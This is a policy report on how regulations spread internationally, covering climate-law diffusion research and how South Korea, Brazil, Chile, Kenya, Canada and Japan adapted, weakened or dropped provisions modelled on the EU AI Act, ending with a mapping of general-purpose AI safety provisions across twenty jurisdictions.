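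The study mainly compares three international causes. Harmonisation means that a treaty or EU law obliges countries to adopt a rule. Communication covers everything that requires only contact between governments, including learning and emulation. The study measures it by the international organisations that two countries both belong to, giving more weight to long membership and to organisations whose members meet often. Regulatory competition means that countries adjust their rules under pressure from trade. The study measures this pressure by trade between the two countries and the openness of their economies.

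The table shows how much more similar a pair of countries became over a decade, in percentage points, after allowing for income, culture, pollution and political demand. Each figure is the published estimate multiplied by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pairs, except for EU membership, which a pair either shares or doesn't.

| What the two countries share | All items | Having the policy | Settings |
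|---|---|---|---|
| EU membership | +3.0 (weak) | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| Newly joined treaties and organisations with binding rules | +4.0 | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| Long membership of organisations that meet often | +3.6 | +6.4 | −2.1 (weak) |
| Trade with each other | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

"Weak" marks results significant only at the 10 percent level. Binding rules made countries more alike both in whether they had a policy and in how strict it was. Contact between governments did more than binding rules to spread policies, but it did nothing to align how strict they were. An official who hears at a conference that Sweden limits sulphur emissions can take the idea home, but local power stations may oppose Sweden's specific limit.

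One exception is industrial discharges of heavy metals into rivers. No binding international rules covered them, yet countries' limits became stricter and more alike. Holzinger and colleagues attribute much of this to discussions within the EU about a common water policy. Hungary copied Germany's standards before it joined the EU.

The study measures communication indirectly, because nobody recorded who talked to whom. Countries that join many organisations together may be alike in ways that the study's controls miss, a problem known as homophily. The 276 pairs come from only 24 countries, so they provide less evidence than 276 independent pairs would. Most of these countries are rich and European, so they are a poor guide to how contact affects countries such as Kenya or Peru.

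### The California effect and the race to the bottom

The California effect, which the American political scientist David Vogel described in 1995, is the tendency of trade to make rules stricter. California tightened its limits on car exhaust, and most US states soon followed. Carmakers could not afford to lose the Californian market, so they built cleaner cars. After that, similar limits elsewhere cost them little and could even help them against rivals that still made dirtier cars. Anu Bradford's Brussels effect applies similar reasoning to the EU.

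The opposite worry is a race to the bottom. A steelworks in a country with strict emission rules has to buy filters that its foreign competitors don't need. It lobbies for weaker rules or threatens to leave, its government agrees to weaken them, and other governments then weaken their own rules.

Both accounts can be true because they concern different kinds of rule. A product standard applies to everything on sale, so foreign manufacturers must meet it too. A process standard applies to the factory, so it raises costs only for domestic producers. AI rules divide in a similar way, with labels on generated images resembling a product standard and outside audits during development resembling a process standard.

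The evidence for the California effect is less clear than the story suggests. In Holzinger and colleagues' data, 17 percent of countries limited carbon monoxide from cars in 1970, and all did by 2000. But the EU had common rules on car exhaust throughout that period, so the data can't show how many countries would have followed their trading partners without those rules. Rules on refrigerator energy efficiency spread even faster, from none of the countries in 1990 to 88 percent in 2000, but they too became an international obligation during that decade.

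There is even less evidence of a race to the bottom in the law itself. Environmental rules in the 24 countries became much stricter over the thirty years, and trade had no clear effect on how alike they became. Limits on river pollution are process standards, so they should have loosened if the theory were right, but they tightened. This may be partly because companies seldom relocate to avoid environmental costs.

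Holzinger and colleagues offer two reasons not to dismiss competition altogether. Governments may have agreed on common standards because they expected a race to the bottom, in which case the measured effect of harmonisation includes that of competition. A race may also happen in enforcement, where laggards can adopt a strict rule for the sake of their reputation and then apply it loosely. The study compares laws and programmes, so it would not detect this. The energy taxes show a third possibility, that competition weakens a rule as governments adopt it. Finland kept its tax but cut the rates for industry.

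### A yearly chance of adopting

Political scientists often study the spread of a policy with an event-history model, also called a hazard model. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used one in 1990 to study how lotteries spread among American states. The model estimates the hazard, the probability that a country that has not yet adopted a policy will adopt it in a given year. Once a country adopts the policy, it leaves the data.

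A common version is

ln(h<sub>it</sub> ÷ (1 − h<sub>it</sub>)) = a + b N<sub>i,t−1</sub> + c X<sub>it</sub>

- h<sub>it</sub> is the hazard for country i in year t. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1.
- N<sub>i,t−1</sub> is the number of country i's neighbours that had adopted by the end of the previous year. Neighbours can be countries on the same border, trading partners or members of the same network.
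- b measures the neighbours' influence, and zero means none.
- X<sub>it</sub> stands for domestic conditions such as income, with the effect c, and a sets the starting level.

Suppose a country has a 5 percent chance each year of passing a law on AI incident reporting when none of its neighbours has one, and each neighbour that passes such a law doubles the odds, so that b is ln 2, or about 0.69. After one neighbour has acted, the odds rise from 5:95 to 10:95, a probability of 9.5 percent.

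| Year | Neighbours with the law at the start | Chance of adopting this year, if it has not yet done so | Chance of still having no law at the end | The same chance if neighbours had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.5% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 17.4% | 71.0% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 29.6% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

The fourth column is the product of the yearly chances of not adopting the law. At the end of year 3, for example, it is 0.95 × 0.905 × 0.826, or 71 percent. The country has a 59 percent chance of adopting the law within five years, compared with 23 percent if its neighbours had no influence.

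Researchers work backwards from the dates when each country adopted to the values of a, b and c that make those dates most likely. The estimate of b is above zero if countries adopted sooner when their neighbours had acted than similar countries did when theirs had not.

A shared shock can produce the same result, so researchers add a separate term for each year, as in the party studies. The estimate of b then depends on countries having different neighbours.

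The model also treats adoption as final and all adoptions as equal. Australia's Clean Energy Act would count as an adoption even though parliament repealed it in 2014, and an energy tax that exempts steelworks would count the same as one that doesn't. To study AI rules, a researcher would have to apply the model to one provision at a time and record each provision's strength separately.

### What makes countries pass climate laws

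A country can pass many climate laws, so a model of first adoption doesn't suit them. In *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015) instead modelled how many laws each country passed each year. Their data covered 419 laws that 63 countries passed between 1990 and 2012. The count was zero in about 80 percent of country-years.

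Fankhauser and colleagues found that countries pass more climate laws when other countries have already passed more, and concluded that the spread of policies between countries is a strong and neglected influence. The finding is weaker than it looks because their measure of foreign influence, the number of laws in all other countries, is almost the same for every country in a given year. If 150 laws exist in some year, ten of them German and one Kenyan, then Germany faces 140 foreign laws and Kenya 149. The model has a term for each year that absorbs the shared total of 150, so the only difference left is that Germany has ten laws of its own and Kenya has one. The positive result may therefore mean only that countries with few climate laws passed more new ones than countries that already had many. They added a time trend for each country in case the measure was picking up a general rise in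 legislation, and got very similar results, but this doesn't remove the problem.

Their result for the host countries of climate summits is easier to interpret because hosting differs between countries. In the year of a UN climate summit and the two years after it, the host passed about twice as many climate laws as it otherwise would have. Hosts were no more active than usual in the two years before, which makes it less likely that governments volunteered because they already had laws in preparation. But there had been only 19 summits by 2013, 17 of them in advanced democracies. Governments have also held AI summits since 2023, so researchers could eventually run the same test on their hosts.

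Binding treaty targets seem to have led countries to pass more climate laws. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for developed countries and some former communist ones. From 2006 to 2009, countries with targets passed an average of 0.87 climate laws per country per year, compared with 0.50 in the other countries. Before 2002 there was no statistically clear difference. The countries with targets were also mostly richer, so the treaty may not explain the whole gap.

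*The political economy of passing climate change legislation* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015), a companion article, found no significant overall difference between left-wing and right-wing governments in passing climate laws. Democracies were less likely to pass these laws just before an election, and strong executives could pass them more easily. If AI follows the same pattern, a bill's chances may depend as much on the date of the next election as on which party federation the government belongs to.

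### GLOBE, a network of legislators with a subject

The climate law data came out of work with GLOBE, the closest precedent for a parliamentary network on AI. Legislators including Al Gore and John Kerry founded GLOBE in 1991, before the Rio Earth Summit. Its members joined because they cared about the environment, while the IPU consists of whole parliaments, including members with no interest in AI. IPS's *Q&A* (2014) reported that GLOBE had members from more than 80 countries when it met in Mexico City in June 2014.

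One of GLOBE's three main kinds of work has been a climate dialogue, which it ran from 2005 for legislators from different parties in the major economies. According to GLOBE International's *GLOBE Climate Legislation Study* (2011), the participants came from 15 countries and the EU, which together produced about three-quarters of the world's greenhouse gases. Experts briefed the legislators, who compared experiences and looked for common ground between parties.

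It also ran projects on particular laws. One cost $2 million and in two years built a network of legislators from almost 40 countries to work on land use, forests and oceans, according to an evaluation for UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Another used a $1 million grant from GEF, an international environmental fund, to work with parliaments in Brazil, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Indonesia and Mexico on forest legislation.

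The third kind of work was counting laws. GLOBE began this in 2010 with researchers at the London School of Economics, who later took over the project. GLOBE Legislators' *Climate Change Laws of the World* (2025) counts 54 climate laws and policies in 1997, 426 in 2009, 804 in 2014 and more than 5,000 now. Only part of this growth is new legislation, because coverage also grew, from 33 countries in a 2013 edition to 99 in the 2015 edition. Even so, the study described actual laws that legislators could copy and let them compare their own country with others. By contrast, the IPU's list of parliamentary actions on AI includes seminars.

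It is harder to tell whether GLOBE changed any legislation. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office (2012) rated the land-use project's effectiveness as highly satisfactory and noted "linkages" between its work and national biodiversity laws. A linkage could mean that the project led to a law, or that it recruited legislators who were already writing one. *A very human business* (2019) draws on interviews with GLOBE legislators and provides better evidence of how the network worked. The legislators had learnt from each other, particularly about politics, and left summits with a sense of unity and renewed motivation. A legislator might learn, for example, how a foreign colleague won over a hostile finance minister, which a resolution would not explain. But interviews with participants can't show what they would have done without GLOBE.

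GLOBE says that its members often passed the laws it counted, but it may have attracted the legislators who were already most likely to pass them. Fankhauser and colleagues did not include GLOBE membership in their model, though they could have. A test of GLOBE's effect would compare a country before and after its legislators joined, and with similar countries whose legislators never did.

GLOBE also had an advantage that legislators interested in AI lack, because its work followed a calendar of UN climate negotiations, with treaties that needed national laws to carry them out. Before the 2015 Paris summit, for example, GLOBE called on parliaments to review their governments' climate plans every year. The UN still treats legislators in those negotiations as non-state actors, with the same status as campaign groups.

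### Climate targets without a strong enforcer

GLOBE Legislators holds up the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 as the model for other laws. The act makes emission cuts legally binding, limits emissions through carbon budgets, and sets up an independent Climate Change Committee to advise the government. Many later framework laws, which set a country's overall approach to climate change, followed its example.

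Mexico passed its General Law on Climate Change in 2012. According to the World Bank (2013), Mexico was the first developing country, and the second country overall, to have such a law. GLOBE's 2015 study mentioned Mexico alongside the UK as a country with ambitious, legally binding targets.

The two laws set their targets differently. The UK measures its cuts against its actual 1990 emissions. Mexico's law aimed to reduce emissions by 30 percent by 2020 compared with "business as usual", a forecast of emissions without new policies. If the forecast for 2020 is 1,000 million tonnes, the target allows 700 million. If officials raise the forecast to 1,100 million, the target allows 770 million without any change to the law.

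The greater loss was in the means of carrying out the law. In *Mexico's General Law on Climate Change*, Averchenkova and Guzman (2018) drew lessons from the law's first six years. They write that unclear mandates can seriously hinder coordination and implementation, and that a climate law needs a clear plan for financing and strong accountability, including an independent and effective body to evaluate policy. These are the hardest parts to copy from another country's statute because they require money, staff and a ministry willing to let others judge its work.

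Some countries have similarly passed laws without completing the work behind them. GLOBE's 2015 study found that 64 countries had frameworks for adapting to climate change, but only 37 had completed a fully comprehensive assessment of the risks they faced. Data protection laws showed the same pattern, with impact assessments among the provisions legislators copied least.

Mexico's law had some effect. Averchenkova and Guzman found that debating and adopting a climate law raises political awareness and helps a consensus to survive. LSE's *Strengthening Mexico's Climate Law* (2025) reports that a new generation of nine subnational climate laws has since followed, and examines ways to improve the national one. Kenya passed a Climate Change Act in 2016 and added rules for carbon markets in 2023. The first version of an imported law may be a poor predictor of what a country eventually enforces.

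## How national governments weaken the rules they import

Legislators can weaken an imported AI rule by keeping the heading of a provision, such as "risk assessment", and changing a verb, a number or the party responsible. Finland weakened its energy tax and Mexico weakened its climate target in much the same way.

### Seven ways a clause loses force

The table compares clauses from South Korea's AI Framework Act, its implementing decree and Kenya's 2026 AI bill with the nearest clauses in the EU's AI Act. The Kenyan entries come from the Senate's official summary of the bill, the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026).

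| Change | EU AI Act | Nearest clause abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | High-risk uses at work include hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring staff | South Korea: the list of "high-impact" uses names hiring but not the management of existing staff |
| Higher threshold | Extra safety duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | South Korea: they start at 10<sup>26</sup> |
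| "Must" becomes "should" | Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights | South Korea: companies must "endeavour" to assess it |
| Duty moves from provider to deployer | Providers must manage the risks of high-risk systems, and authorities can fine them if they don't | Kenya: providers and deployers both have the duty, but the offence is to deploy a system without the assessment |
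| Findings stay private | Deployers who assess the effect on rights must notify the authority of the results | Kenya: the commissioner reviews assessments only for systems in the public sector |
| Regulator with little power | Fines for breaking the high-risk rules reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | South Korea: fines stop at 30 million won (about $20,000), and for most duties the company must first ignore an order |
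| Grace period | Authorities can fine companies as soon as the high-risk rules apply | South Korea: no fines for at least the first year |

The Korean clauses may not come from the EU. Korean legislators merged 19 of their own bills into their Act, and its compute threshold may have come from the United States, where President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's S.B. 53 both used 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The evidence of borrowing is stronger for Kenya. Capital FM Kenya's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) describes the Kenyan bill as partly modelled on the EU's Act, with the same four levels of risk.

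The simplest difference is that South Korea sets a higher computing threshold than the EU. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations has to test it for systemic risks and report serious incidents in the EU, but has neither duty in South Korea. Developers above the Korean threshold must set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents and send the science ministry the results of their safety work, but the Korean Act doesn't separately require them to report each serious incident, as the EU does.

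Small changes also add up, even when no single clause looks especially weak. A Korean bank that buys software to screen loan applicants has to draw up a risk management plan, but it can skip the assessment of fundamental rights without penalty. If it ignores the plan as well, the ministry has to investigate and order it to comply. The bank can be fined only if it refuses to obey the order, and the fine is at most $20,000.

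The Kenyan bill also weakened the ban on "unacceptable" systems by not specifying which practices it covers. The EU's Act lists the practices it prohibits, but the digest of the Kenyan bill defines the category only as systems that "pose severe threats", and leaves the classification to the commissioner and the exceptions to regulations. The law firm Oraro quotes a similar definition of high-risk systems, which ends with "as prescribed by regulations". Parliament could have passed the whole bill without deciding whether police may use facial recognition in the street.

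### South Korea: a law in force and a fight over its details

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its risk-based structure resembles the EU's, with special duties for sensitive uses and for the largest models. Legislators did not include a list of bans like the EU's, although civil society groups had asked for one. They also replaced "high-risk", the term in earlier bills, with "high-impact".

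The government then decided to spend the first year on guidance instead of fines. The American cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) has praised this approach as a reference for other countries, according to the Korean news report *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026). AWS sells AI services in Korea, so it benefits from the leniency it recommends. If other governments take its advice, the grace period will spread abroad, with or without the law.

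Korean companies did need the guidance. By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the duty to tell users about AI and label its output (조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Firms also struggled to tell whether their systems counted as high-impact. In November a lawyer at a Seoul conference criticised the Act for leaving unclear who owes which duty, and for having too few procedures to help victims when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident (reported in 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

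Besides clarity, business groups have asked for changes to the rules and a longer grace period. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, proposed 19 changes. It objected in particular to treating AI that a company uses only internally like a service for customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' body, asked the government to extend the grace period, which ends in January 2027. It argued that fining companies before the detailed criteria are final would create confusion (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*).

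The employers' concern about timing is reasonable. The government is rewriting its guideline on which systems are high-impact and has promised to publish it by the middle of 2027, though it is aiming for January, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Companies could therefore face fines for up to five months under criteria that officials have already decided to replace.

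Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act in the six weeks to 3 August 2026 (안 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The main bills differ in the direction of their changes, and not every change would weaken the Act.

| Sponsor | Proposed change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Seong-won, People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety | Stricter |
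| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Make companies limit in advance what AI agents are authorised to do | Stricter |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact | Stricter |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty | Looser |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Make developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible labels | More precise |

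Jeon's bill would restore most of the workplace scope in the first row of the earlier table. Ahn's would bring Korea closer to the EU's division of labour between providers and deployers. *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진…이용거부권·설명요구권 보장* (박, 2026) reported in September that the country's media regulator also plans a separate law that would give AI users a right to refuse AI and a right to an explanation. None of these proposals would appear in a comparison between the EU's Act and the Korean Act of 2024.

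### Brazil and Chile: bills that outlived their timetables

A commission of jurists drafted Brazil's bill, which Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in May 2023. It adopted the EU's approach of banning some uses of AI and putting stricter duties on others, and it required companies to report serious incidents. It went further than the EU in requiring suppliers to carry out a preliminary risk assessment of every AI system before putting it on the market.

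Brazil's Senate weakened its AI bill before passing it in December 2024. The preliminary risk assessment became a recommended practice for most systems and stayed compulsory only for general-purpose and generative AI. Opposition senators also had social networks' recommendation algorithms removed from the high-risk list. In the EU, the European Parliament had added the recommender systems of very large platforms to its own high-risk list in June 2023, but negotiators removed them before the end of that year. Brazil's Senate kept incident reporting, perhaps because it costs companies little until something goes wrong.

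The bill then slowed in the lower house. In June 2026 the speaker, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur was still drafting his text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. The delay left companies without a general AI law but subject to the electoral court's strict and immediate rules.

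Brazilian lawmakers are considering parts of AI regulation in separate bills. In June, a lower house committee approved a consumer rights bill that would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee later backed a proposal to apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). If these bills pass first, Brazil may get some of the EU-style rights without the risk categories that came with them.

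Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024. The bill's duties for high-risk systems closely follow the EU's, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The main change is that companies classify their own systems and nobody certifies them before they go on sale, though the EU also lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Chile gave enforcement to a data protection agency that another law had just created and that was not due to start work until December 2026.

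Chile's Chamber of Deputies sent the bill to the Senate in late 2025, and the government that had written it left office in March 2026. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026, describe Chile as still legislating. The new government leans towards deregulation, so further cuts to the bill are possible, but this forecast is based on the government's general politics.

### Kenya: strict on paper, then shelved

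The Kenyan bill was weaker than the EU's Act in some places and harsher in others. It classed any system used in critical sectors such as healthcare, finance, employment and agriculture as high-risk, whereas the EU lists particular uses within sectors and doesn't include agriculture. The bill also required companies to study how their AI affected jobs and to retrain workers. Unlike the EU's Act, it carried prison terms of up to two years, including for directors who knew of an offence and failed to act with due diligence.

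The fines were small by comparison. The digest gives a maximum of five million shillings (about $39,000), regardless of the company's size. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) also mentions a percentage of annual turnover, which isn't in the digest. If the digest is right, the maximum fine would have been a heavier burden for a Nairobi start-up than for Google.

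Roughly the same objection stopped Kenya's AI bill. Senator Karen Nyamu, a nominated member from the ruling party, published the bill in February 2026, shortly after the High Court issued an order on a petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI. In October the Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected it. According to Ngugi, the committee thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. In December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national AI policy.

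*The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, by the parliamentary monitor Mzalendo, records no vote by the Senate. But the Senate had shown its priorities before the bill's first reading on 2 April. A motion from the previous week, recorded in Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026), called on the ministry for a policy to promote AI and expressed concern that the lack of a framework would hold back start-ups.

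When the bill failed, Kenya lost all its imported provisions at once, including the public register of high-risk systems and the commissioner's power to inspect them. The bill appears to have had no duty to report serious incidents, since the digest mentions none. Of the four practices that participants at the Kuala Lumpur conference wanted banned, the digest explicitly covers only deepfake impersonation.

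### Canada and Japan: choosing not to regulate

The 2022 text of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act included an early form of incident reporting. Whoever was responsible for a high-impact system had to notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, as Kenya's did four years later, and gave enforcement to an official in the minister's own department. Technology companies called the bill vague, and civil society groups objected that the enforcer wouldn't be independent.

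The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so no minister had to defend killing it. The government later decided not to replace it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI that spring, said in June 2025 that the government would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits. He also doubted the value of regulating alone while the United States and China were not interested, which is an example of competition between governments.

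Canada's parliament is still studying AI. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence, Number 024* (2026) records a January 2026 hearing on the challenges of AI and its regulation. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology must finish its own study of AI's risks and benefits by 31 December 2026.

Japan passed a general AI law in May 2025, but it promotes AI and hardly regulates it. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance and advice, but the law has no fines. Companies must cooperate with public policy and should try to use AI to become more efficient. The government argued that Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI, that much of the public was worried about it, and that existing criminal and sectoral laws already covered many of the harms. A company that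 refuses advice under the AI law can still be prosecuted if it commits fraud.

### Who asked for the cuts?

Industry requests are the best documented source of pressure. The Korean federations published theirs, and committee members in Nairobi repeated the arguments of local developers. Large American companies lobby several governments. AWS criticised Canada's bill in Ottawa in 2024 and praised Korea's leniency in Seoul in 2026. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The same reasoning supports moving duties from provider to deployer. These records show what companies wanted, but showing that a request changed a given clause would require drafts from before and after the meeting.

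The US government has also openly opposed foreign digital rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. In a memorandum that month, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and other measures against American firms. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In July the US trade representative opened an investigation of Brazil's trade practices, including its treatment of social media companies.

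This campaign can explain only some of the weakening, because much of it happened before Trump took office. Brazil's Senate softened its bill and Korea passed its Act in December 2024, and Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before the inauguration. Korea's ministry had published its plan for a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> by September 2025. In November, Korea and the United States issued a joint statement in which Korea promised that American firms would not face "unnecessary barriers" in its laws on digital services. The statement mentions network fees and online platforms but not the AI Act. The campaign could have encouraged Korea's grace period or Canada's decision not to start again, but nobody has produced a document showing that it did.

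Trade agreements could also restrict particular AI provisions. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, and the US–Japan digital trade agreement of 2019 both forbid governments to demand a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale. Regulators can still demand the code for a specific investigation. A law that made every developer hand over its code before release would probably break this rule, but a duty to report incidents or submit test results probably wouldn't, because neither requires the code. The agreements therefore probably allow most of the safety provisions that Canada and Japan chose not to adopt.

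Domestic industrial aims are easier to trace. South Korea plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust (박, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 told public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). In Brazil, the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, argued during his election campaign that the country could not miss its chance in the digital economy (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). A government that hopes to build its own large models has a reason to prefer a high compute threshold. Applying this to Korea is an inference, but a fairly natural one.

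### The case for changing imported rules

Calling every change a weakening assumes that the EU's AI Act was right for every country. Kenya has fewer of the standards bodies, testing laboratories and technical staff that the Act relies on, and a start-up adapting open-source tools for farmers can't afford the paperwork required of a medical device company.

HapaKenya (2026) also objects that the Kenyan bill's new bodies would duplicate the country's data protection commissioner and communications authority, which could take on AI. It adds that the bill criminalised AI content that causes harm or defamation without defining those terms, which could have exposed satirists to prosecution. Deleting that clause would have made the bill weaker but better. *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* (Gichana, 2026) describes the bill as an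 unusually hard approach at a time when other countries prefer flexible principles.

There is also a serious argument for moving duties to deployers. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner*, argues that Kenya can't force foreign developers to open up their systems but can regulate how people use them in Kenya. Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, reaches the same conclusion for all countries without a leading AI developer. They can't license or tax the companies that build the models, so he thinks governing deployment is the workable option. On this view, Kenya could enforce a duty on a Nairobi bank that uses AI, but not one on a Californian provider.

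One objection to regulating deployers is that they often can't see the danger. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them to every system built on it. Because one model serves many purposes, those capabilities may not be visible from any single application. A bank can check whether its loan software discriminates, but it can't find out whether the underlying model would help someone attack a power grid, and it has little reason to look. The argument for regulating deployers is therefore strong for discrimination but weak for the dangers that motivate compute thresholds.

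There is also a political argument for lighter rules, which may be easier to pass and can be strengthened later. Kenya's bill was more ambitious than Korea's Act, and Kenya ended the year with no AI law. California passed S.B. 53 a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. Legislators can strengthen a soft provision by amending it, as some in Korea are now trying to do, but some soft rules may never be strengthened. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports experts' view that the national principles South Korea announced in August 2026 were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government promised checklists for companies to apply to themselves.

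### A test for telling adaptation from dilution

The two sides can misunderstand each other because one looks at the reasons for a change and the other at its effect. A government may have an excellent reason for a change that leaves people unprotected. The following test separates the reasons for a change from its effect.

1. Describe the job that the original provision does: who learns of a danger, when, and who can then act.
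2. Identify the local obstacle that the change is meant to solve, with evidence that doesn't come only from the companies under regulation.
3. Check whether somebody in the importing country will still do the job, with the necessary information and legal power, now or by a fixed date.

If the answer to the last question is yes, the change is adaptation, even if the new text looks weaker. Otherwise it is dilution, though a good answer to the second question can make it defensible.

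Korea's AI rules are meant to make companies label AI content and control the risks of high-impact systems, with the ministry able to punish those that don't. There is a real obstacle to this, and the evidence for it includes the ministry's help-desk figures and its decision to rewrite the guideline. The current grace period counts as adaptation because the duties already apply and fines become possible in January 2027. Extending it until the new guideline appears, with June 2027 as the limit, would still be adaptation. An extension without a date would not, because nobody could then say when the ministry would be able to act. Even with the short extension, Korea could start fining companies before Europe does, since the EU's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

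The Kenyan bill's offence of deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment is weaker than the EU rule, though Kenya has a good reason for the change. In the EU, the provider does the assessment because it has the test records, and an authority can fine it for failing to. Kenya has little power over a foreign developer with no office there, so its bill would prosecute the deployer instead. But the deployer often lacks the information needed for the assessment, an obstacle that Okoro and Radeljić described for African banks. The commissioner could have demanded this information from providers, though a vendor in another country could have ignored the request.

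A small addition might have fixed this. The bill could have allowed banks, hospitals and public bodies to deploy a high-risk system only if the vendor's contract gave them the test records and required it to warn them of serious incidents. A foreign vendor that refused would lose the sale, and Kenya could enforce the rule without taking action against anyone in California. Deployers would then have had the information they needed for their assessment, and the clause would have passed the test while still naming only local companies.

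## Which AI safety provisions have spread so far

South Korea, Brazil, Chile and Kenya all took up rules like those in the EU's AI Act, and all four weakened, delayed or dropped some of them. Four cases can't show how common this is. The best count comes from Schwab and colleagues, who in August 2026 mapped twenty jurisdictions' provisions on general-purpose AI one by one.

### How the mapping works

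The sample covers the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Brazil, Chile and Peru in Latin America; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. None has a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in S.B. 53. Published estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that threshold. The study leaves out the United States and China, so it doesn't cover American state laws such as S.B. 53. The researchers chose the sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and they warn against applying the results to other countries.

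A law, guideline, strategy or bill qualified if it defined general-purpose AI (or a subclass such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to such models. The researchers found 101 of these texts, containing 382 provisions in four areas:

- assessing systemic risk, meaning harm that could disrupt a whole sector or lead to a serious AI incident
- testing models, or checking claims about them
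- prohibitions, along with monitoring for breaches
- reporting serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure.

Most trackers list only the rules that exist, so a country without a rule looks the same as a country that nobody has checked. Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites with the same terms everywhere, then asked outside experts whether they had missed anything. Where they still found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence", for a total of 205. South Africa has one in every area, because the government withdrew its only candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026. A better-funded search might overturn some of these absences.

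The study records what texts require, which can differ from what companies do. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as an instruction to "obey". Suppliers seeking government contracts must also meet the tests in Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI. In the UAE, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence. The researchers learnt this from experts, and they held full interviews on only three jurisdictions, so there may be similar cases elsewhere.

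Each section of a text usually counts as one provision, so a country that has written a lot can have a high total even if its rules are weak. The researchers built their categories from the EU's AI Act and from OECD and G7 texts, which helps explain why the EU covers them most fully.

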